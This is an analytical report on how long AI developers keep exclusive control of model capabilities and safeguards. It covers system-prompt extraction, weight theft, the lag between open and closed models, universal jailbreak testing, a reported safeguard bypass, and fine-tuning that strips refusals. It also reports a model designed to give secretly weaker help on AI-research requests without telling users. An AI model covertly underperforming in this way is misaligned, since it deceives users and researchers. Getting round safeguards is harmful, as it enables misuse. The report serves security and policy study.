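Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. Within two days Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, recovered its instructions, which included the code name Sydney, and Microsoft confirmed that they were genuine. In February 2025, users of xAI's Grok found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A senior xAI engineer acknowledged it and said an employee had added it without approval.

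Without such confirmation, it can be hard to tell whether a recovered prompt is real, because a language model can make up a convincing one. Getting the same long text in many separate conversations is good evidence that the prompt is real, though small details may still be wrong.

A model can also reveal text it was trained on, even if that text isn't in its prompt. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and within days a user named Richard Weiss had pieced together a document of roughly 10,000 words about the character and values that Claude should have. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had trained the model on such a document, and said that most of the recovered versions were fairly faithful to it. Although the weights had stayed on Anthropic's servers, the model had memorised enough of the document for Weiss to reconstruct it from the model's answers.

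These secrets lasted only days once people became curious, but losing them seems to have done the developers little harm. Anthropic had been publishing the main system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, and published a full version of the values document in January 2026. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025.

### How much security developers promise

After interviewing 32 experts, RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They range from stolen passwords and bribery to armed break-ins, and include extraction and distillation through an API. RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should probably stop:

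| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations |

The higher levels require much more than better software. SL3 needs two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. At SL5, weights that aren't being used to serve customers stay on a network with no outside connection. RAND judged that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

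Developers have promised less than SL5. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new security standard should protect the weights against criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. The standard excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers, which puts it at roughly SL3 or slightly below. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's levels directly, recommending SL2 for models that could give serious help to cyberattackers and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

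Anthropic also said in 2025 that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. This takes advantage of the weights' size. The hypothetical model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes. Suppose a system serves 50 users at once, and sends each of them 50 tokens a second at about 4 bytes per token. It needs to send only 10,000 bytes a second, and at that rate a thief would need

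```
200,000,000,000 / 10,000 = 20,000,000 seconds, or about 231 days
```

to copy the weights. But a system that serves 50,000 users needs a limit 1,000 times as high, which would let the thief finish in under six hours. This may be one reason why RAND's experts argued about whether such limits are effective or would get in the way of ordinary use. Dividing the service into many small systems, each with its own limit, would help only if a thief couldn't take part of the weights from each.

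Limits on data transfer do much less to protect a developer's methods, since the idea behind a better way to train a model may fit on one page. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these methods and lists 44 ways they could leak. The experts consulted for the paper thought that every kind of attacker could easily exploit human weaknesses, such as employees talking too freely at conferences or social events. The main defence is to divide information so that few people know a whole method, but this makes it harder for researchers to work together.

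A developer could lose its exclusive capability if its methods were stolen, even if its weights stayed secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods are a year out of date needs about 2.8 times as much computing (2^(12/8)) to match the leader. Learning the leader's methods would remove that disadvantage, though the rival would still have to pay for its own training run.

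## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

When an open-weight model matches a closed one, the closed model's developer no longer has that capability to itself, whether the rival copied it or worked independently. Recent estimates put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed ones, depending on the tests and how researchers calculate the lag.

### Measuring the lag

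The basic way to measure the lag is to choose a level of performance, find when the first closed model and the first open model reached it, and average the difference over many levels. This needs a scale that stays useful for years. Most benchmarks don't last that long, because they can't be used to distinguish the leading models once those models get nearly everything right.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into a single scale using this formula:

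```
score = σ(α × (C − D))
```

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73%. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if enough other models link those benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the same approach, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

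OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 150 on this index on 7 August 2025. In Epoch AI's data, the first open-weight model to reach 150 was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 and came out 256 days later, on 20 April 2026.

The lag is much shorter when measured from Kimi's own score of 151.6. The first closed model to reach that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, 153 days before Kimi. The two estimates differ because scores rise in jumps, and the closed models went from 150 to above 153 in one step.

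The estimated lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch considers an open model to have caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. By that rule, open models were four months behind on average between January and late May 2026. If open models had to score strictly higher, the average lag would be six months.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists these estimates:

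| Published | What Epoch measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability since January 2023 | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The first two figures don't show that the gap widened. Epoch AI gave the October 2025 estimate a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and it changed its method before the next estimate. The earlier method averaged only over levels that open models had already reached, which is like estimating how long copy protection lasts by looking only at products that have been cracked. For example, it would exclude the lag behind Gemini 3 Pro, which no open model in the data had matched by 28 May 2026. That lag was at least 191 days and still growing. The later method avoids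 this problem by calculating a lag for every day.

The lag has also varied widely around the average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in mid-2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B closed the gap with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which used different tests for each period, found that DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out.

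### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo

The most recent comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score.

| | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Ergo (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 337 | 323 |
| First closed model at that level | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 |
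| Weights published | 4 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Lag on that day | 64 days | 175 days |
| Lag on 3 December | 93 days | 177 days |

On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model, and Ergo was the best open model from the United States. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Kimi's lag grew from 64 to 93 days, although the model hadn't changed, because the lag increases by one day every day until a better open model comes out. The lag is therefore at its lowest on the day of release. If a new open leader appeared every 90 days, each 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be 64 + 45 = 109 days.

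However, a developer can lose its exclusive hold on a capability before a rival publishes any weights, because the rival may already be selling access to its model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported on the launch of Kimi K3 on 17 July, ten days before Moonshot planned to release the weights.

### Results on unpublished tests

The Axios headline relied partly on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Arena ranked Kimi K3 above Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Raschka puts Kimi K3 at 95 days behind when its weights came out. It looked further behind at exploiting software flaws, where The Decoder reported that it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. That result is preliminary, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, based it on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

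Developers choose which results to announce and may tune their models to well-known tests. In spring 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks CAISI had chosen in advance. DeepSeek's own results showed the model level with closed models released about two months earlier, but CAISI's showed it about eight months behind.

| Benchmark | Public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
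| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (translating programs into another language) | No | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Largely secret | 79% | 46% |

On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro across all tests, which means that its odds of solving a task were roughly 13 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

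The comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that DeepSeek tuned its model to public tests. The unpublished tests also involve different kinds of work, such as long programming jobs, which open models may be worse at. When both models score above 90%, a test can't show much of a gap. CAISI ruled out a badly configured model as the explanation by reproducing DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond.

*How far behind are open models?*, a broader comparison, found a similar pattern, with open models lagging by 8–10 months on eight private benchmarks and 4–6 months on nine public ones. Epoch also thinks its four-month figure may be too low for this reason.

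Government tests of hacking ability suggest that the gap has narrowed. In July 2026 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, put the best open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 tests of specific skills. On those tests, according to the newsletter Import AI, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 most closely matched a Claude model released 4.3 months earlier. The lag was longer on tasks with many steps. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Zhipu's next model near the longer end of AISI's range.

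Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete, using data from the evaluation group METR, and found that open models lag by about 4.4 months. It estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, a small error in either rate would move that date a long way, and Epoch's estimates show no sign of such rapid convergence.

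### Models that nobody outside can test

All these comparisons start from a closed model's release, but its developer may have had the model for months by then, or may have a better one it hasn't released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on data that Anthropic published in December, describes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag behind Anthropic's released models therefore understates how far it trailed the company's best model.

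Customers can't use unreleased models, so they are affected only by the lag behind released ones. But if a developer uses its best model for its own research before releasing it, its lead over rivals includes that time. An unreleased model is also much harder to distil, because outsiders can't collect its answers.

The leaders may be speeding up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses figures OpenAI published on 13 of its models. The figures measure each model's error in predicting unseen text from OpenAI's codebase, before the later stages of training. Since early 2026 this error has been falling about seven times as fast as before. If open developers can't match that pace, the lag should eventually grow, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag gives no sign of that yet.

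### How falling costs help rivals

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that this requirement falls about sixfold a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an older estimate of about 2.8-fold. The table shows how much computing a latecomer would need to match a model, as a share of what the first developer used.

| Time since the first model | At sixfold a year | At 2.8-fold a year |
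|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 55% | 71% |
| 1 year | 17% | 35% |
| 2 years | 2.8% | 12.5% |

If the first developer spent $100 million on computing, a rival could match the result two years later with $2.8 million of computing at the faster rate, or $12.5 million at the slower one, even if chips got no cheaper. Many companies could afford either. But after only four months, which is closer to the measured lag, the rival would still need more than half the original computing. Falling cost therefore better explains why a capability eventually becomes common than why somebody matches it so soon.

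Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on Epoch's index. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 11 times the 5.8 × 10²⁴ used for Kimi K2.5. If better algorithms reduce the computation needed sixfold a year, they would account for a factor of only about 2.3 between the two releases, leaving a factor of about five unexplained.

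Distillation could account for much of that gap, since Epoch guessed that it might cut the computing needed severalfold, and so could tuning to public benchmarks. The gap may also be partly an error. Epoch marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative, and Kaplan (2026) wrote in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that outsiders had typically overestimated the computing behind Anthropic's models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

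Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wrote that computing power was perhaps still the most important resource for research, but that algorithmic progress had contributed most of the recent growth in capability. A leading developer therefore has good reason to keep its methods secret.

### Published research, independent work and staff

Developers have become more careful about what they publish. Anthropic gave METR access to confidential evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then removed from the public version most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid publishing information that could speed up other AI developers.

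But plenty of useful research is already public. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by scaling up known approaches to data, algorithms and training, with far fewer resources than its US rivals. Moonshot also develops its own methods, and reported that one change to how a model's layers pass on information cut the computing needed for training by 20%.

DeepSeek R1 is probably the best example of independent rediscovery. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 but hid the model's full reasoning from customers. DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days later. DeepSeek denies having trained R1 on OpenAI's reasoning, and Lambert attributes DeepSeek's success to how quickly it switched to reasoning models. But the release of o1-preview had given DeepSeek the valuable information that the approach worked.

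Closed developers also catch up with one another. Ho and colleagues found in 2025 that the ten best models, including ones from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another on their scale, or about 4.4 months of progress at the frontier's rate of 0.55 units a year. Another closed developer could therefore match a leading developer's exclusive capability within months, even if no open model existed.

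It is much harder to say how much distillation shortens the lag. If distillation were the main reason the lag is short, open models should be furthest behind in skills that closed models refuse to demonstrate. Their lag of 6–7 months in hacking, compared with four months in general, fits this. But they are also about seven months behind on furniture assembly, which no developer has any reason to block. The comparison between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo doesn't settle the question either. Moonshot, which Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, was much closer to the frontier than Amazon, but the two companies also differ in their staff, methods and aims.

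Nobody seems to have measured the effect of staff changing employers. It could be large, because an engineer can remember an idea that saved a former employer months of work, but to outsiders the result would look like independent discovery. The lack of reported thefts from leading developers makes stolen weights a less likely explanation for the steady lag.

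## How long developers keep control of what a model will do

Even after rivals catch up, a developer still decides what its own model will do. It can, for example, forbid the model to help with biological weapons or with breaking into computers. How long such rules hold depends mainly on who runs the model.

| | Hosted by its developer | The same weights in other hands | A rival model trained on its answers |
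|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | The developer | Anyone with a copy | The rival |
| Who can monitor its use? | The developer | Whoever runs each copy | The rival, if it hosts the model |
| Who can restrict users? | The developer | Whoever runs each copy | The rival, if it hosts the model |
| Who can withdraw it? | The developer | Nobody | The rival, unless it has published the weights |

Developers enforce their rules mainly by training the model to refuse certain requests, which changes its weights, and by using classifiers. These are smaller AI systems, separate from the model's weights, that check requests and answers and block forbidden ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that its products Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for the public and has strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is for selected organisations that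 work on computer security. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would presumably have something close to Mythos 5.

### Hours of expert effort

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to break its developer's rules. A universal jailbreak works on most forbidden requests in a field, so it is much more useful to a criminal than a trick that produces one forbidden answer.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, measures safeguards by the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak. In Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the institute, there are further comparisons:

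| What the experts compared | Weaker safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, on other harmful requests and on biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first row shows a roughly fortyfold improvement, but the two times are for different tasks. The expert testing the older model only had to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak, while the experts testing the newer model had to invent one. The second row shows that the improvement was narrow. Developers had put most of their effort into preventing biological misuse, and the same model's safeguards failed in minutes on other subjects.

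The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Its experts had about two years of practice, and it expects a novice would take far longer. But Davies calls time a rough measure and says the team's attacks became more sophisticated whenever the defences improved. A problem that took seven hours in 2025 may therefore have been harder than one that would have taken seven hours in 2023.

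More capable models weren't much harder to jailbreak in a public competition, where capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to the effort developers put into them, so a company that makes little effort can't expect a more capable model to make up for it.

These hours are comparable to the price of a game cheat, but there seems to be no public measure of how long a jailbreak keeps working before the developer blocks it, the equivalent of a cheat's uptime.

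### Anthropic's public challenge

Anthropic first tested a prototype of its classifiers with 183 people, who spent over 3,000 hours in two months trying to break it without finding a universal jailbreak. The prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version and invited the public to attack it from 3 to 10 February 2025.

According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak the company's system. It held for five days. Then, on the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

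The participants had two advantages over a real attacker. An automatic grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough to count, and Anthropic didn't change the classifiers during the week. The classifiers therefore lasted five days without repairs, whereas the developer of a hosted model would normally be watching for suspicious users and updating the system.

Anthropic's researchers have since tested several newer versions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report these results:

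| System | Effort by paid testers | Universal jailbreaks they found | Average time to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 695,000 queries | 4 | 27 hours |
| Classifier that judges each answer together with the request | 226,000 queries | 1 | 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 queries | None | – |
| Final version | Over 1,700 hours | None | – |

The rise from 27 to 100 hours is based on a single jailbreak. Counting attacks that got answers to most of the eight questions gives a slightly larger sample, with 13 found against the earlier classifiers and 2 against the next system. But testers sent the next system far fewer queries, so even if the two systems were equally strong, it would have done at least this well about a quarter of the time.

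The third row also looks better than it should. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, though it took them substantial effort and automated tools. This is a good reason for caution about the final version, which no tester broke. The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 1,700 hours would be

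```
e^(−1,700 / 3,700) = 63%
```

So the final version may be stronger than the one in the 2025 challenge, but this test alone can't establish it.

The evidence that the classifiers became more practical is stronger. The 2025 system refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, or 3,800 requests in a million, and the final version flagged 0.05%, or 500 in a million. False alarms limit how strict a developer can be before customers leave.

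Hours of human work may also be becoming a less useful measure. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of chip time, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Attackers can automate their searches too, although few could afford that much computing.

### The withdrawal and repair of Fable 5

Every request to a hosted model passes through servers that the developer controls or rents. If the developer installs a new classifier there, it applies to every customer's next request. Customers don't have to install anything, and they can't keep using the version without the classifier. The developer can't take back answers that people have already received, but it can stop a jailbreak from producing more.

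Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government learned of this and, on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days of suspension. The repair probably took less time than that, because much of the 19 days may have been spent on discussions with the government. The 99% figure applies only to the bypass that Amazon reported. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak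 eventually.

The repair made Fable 5 flag harmless programming requests more often, but developers can loosen their safeguards as easily as they tighten them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August that cut the number of biology requests the system diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

Hosting also lets a developer apply different rules to different people. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Such measures require the developer to monitor its customers, which some customers dislike.

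### Safeguards that have to survive retraining

None of these controls work once somebody else has the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that the developer can't control who uses a copy or check its inputs and outputs. The person running it can leave out the classifiers, and the UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.

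Researchers have tried to make refusals survive further training. They usually measure how long refusals last in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a batch of examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reported safeguards that withstood hundreds of steps, and described its method as the first to withstand such demanding tests.

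Later that year Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that apparently minor changes to the tests, and even chance differences between runs, could make a seemingly durable safeguard fail. The number of retraining steps a safeguard withstands is therefore weak evidence of durability unless the testers have tried many kinds of retraining. The title of *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) suggests that the problem persists.

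Refusals are fragile partly because the model still has the ability they hide, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal. If the developer removes dangerous material from the data before training, the model may never acquire the ability, in which case the attacker has to teach it to the model.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, while earlier methods had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps. The filtering didn't noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

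This is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is not much training. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

```
6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations
```

A modern data-centre chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could do this in about nine hours, for perhaps a few tens of dollars. That cost would hardly deter anyone working with a small model, though it would rise with the model's size. Collecting that much dangerous text and knowing whether the result is correct would be harder.

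The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. The UK AI Security Institute called the early evidence for filtering promising but said it was unclear how precisely developers could target the filtering.

A developer can't withdraw published weights, so it has to judge the worst case before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) did this for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, by retraining it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI had already released. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers were running thorough tests of this kind.

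### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot applied a form of data filtering to Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) links the decision to growing fears about attacks by autonomous AI.

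The filtered model failed 19% of the tasks, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5%. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had succeeded at only 33%, so anyone who downloaded the new model still got one that was much better at hacking. Filtering removed 9.5 points of what would have been a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth.

Moonshot's filtering also seems to have come much later in training than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. The base had presumably already learned a good deal about hacking. Hacking also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, because someone who can find and fix a flaw already has much of the skill needed to exploit it. Biology may be easier to filter, since a model can do most useful work without knowing how to make a dangerous virus.

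To learn how durable the change is, someone would have to measure how much retraining it takes to bring the score back to 90.5%, because the 9.5-point drop doesn't measure durability.

### What an imitation inherits

A rival that trains its own model on a hosted model's answers doesn't get the hosted model's classifiers, and the rival's model learns refusals only if the training data contain them. There is little direct evidence about which refusals and traits the new model learns, but earlier imitation experiments give some indication.

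Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT copied its style better than its abilities, and that they produced less toxic text than the models they started from. A teacher model's general politeness shows throughout its answers, so a student model can learn it from almost any sample. The same is probably true of tone, length and how often the model expresses uncertainty. Traits that don't show in the text seem to pass only between models with closely related starting weights, as in the experiments on subliminal learning.

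Refusals of dangerous requests are much rarer. A rival collecting examples of good programming will seldom see one and has no reason to keep it. The rival can also remove refusals on purpose. In May 2023 the developer Eric Hartford took refusals and moralising out of the training data for WizardLM, a model trained largely on ChatGPT's answers, and released a version trained on the rest, which refused far less.

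Anthropic argued in February 2026 that models made through unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Tests of DeepSeek's models are consistent with this. In September 2025, CAISI found that one of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models tested. But DeepSeek may have spent less on safeguards, so the results don't show that distillation caused the difference.

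A hosted model's safeguards can still limit what an imitation learns from it. If the model won't demonstrate an attack on a computer network, its answers contain no such demonstrations to copy. Zhipu's reported switch from Fable to models with weaker safeguards is consistent with this. Refusals in effect filter the imitation's training data, but a rival can fill the gap from other sources or train the skill directly.

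### The dispute over closed hosting

The best argument for keeping dangerous capabilities on a developer's servers is that it gives others time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute expects any given capability to become cheaper to reproduce, so safeguards on the leading models can't prevent misuse forever. They can delay it, though, and the institute calls this delay an adaptation buffer. During that time, for example, software companies could use a model like Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in their own code before criminals have anything as good.

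The buffer lasts only until a comparable model is available without the safeguards. Recent estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight models suggest that this usually takes months. The buffer may already have ended in the case of the bypass that led to Fable 5's withdrawal. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and Moonshot usually publishes its models' weights. If the buffer had ended, switching off Fable 5 for 19 days took little away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

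Developers who host a model can also use their control for purposes other than preventing attacks. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it disclosed in the documentation that the model would recognise requests aimed at developing advanced language models and give less effective help without telling the user (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). After an outcry, it apologised and promised to make the restriction visible, but did not remove it.

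Few people were affected, but they included researchers and potential competitors, and they couldn't easily have discovered the restriction by themselves. A developer could also train hidden behaviour into weights that it publishes, but outsiders could then study the model for as long as they liked, and the developer couldn't change it.

Governments can use the same control. One government order, based on what Anthropic described as verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, led the company to cut off a product that it said hundreds of millions of people could use. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners later that month, at the government's request. People who favour strong government oversight may consider this an advantage of hosting. For a company or government outside the United States, it means access to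 an important tool depends on decisions in Washington. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process.

Outsiders also need permission to examine hosted models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the claim came from unnamed sources and that neither company had responded. Even when the institute gets access, its trends report doesn't name the models behind its figures, so customers can't find out which model took 10 minutes to jailbreak and which took seven hours.

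With open weights, anyone can run such tests and publish the results by name. This helps researchers find flaws, but the developer can't fix them in copies that other people hold. For most abilities, wider scrutiny and competition may well be worth that loss of control. The case for hosting is much stronger for the few abilities that could help someone kill large numbers of people, where even a delay of several months could be valuable.
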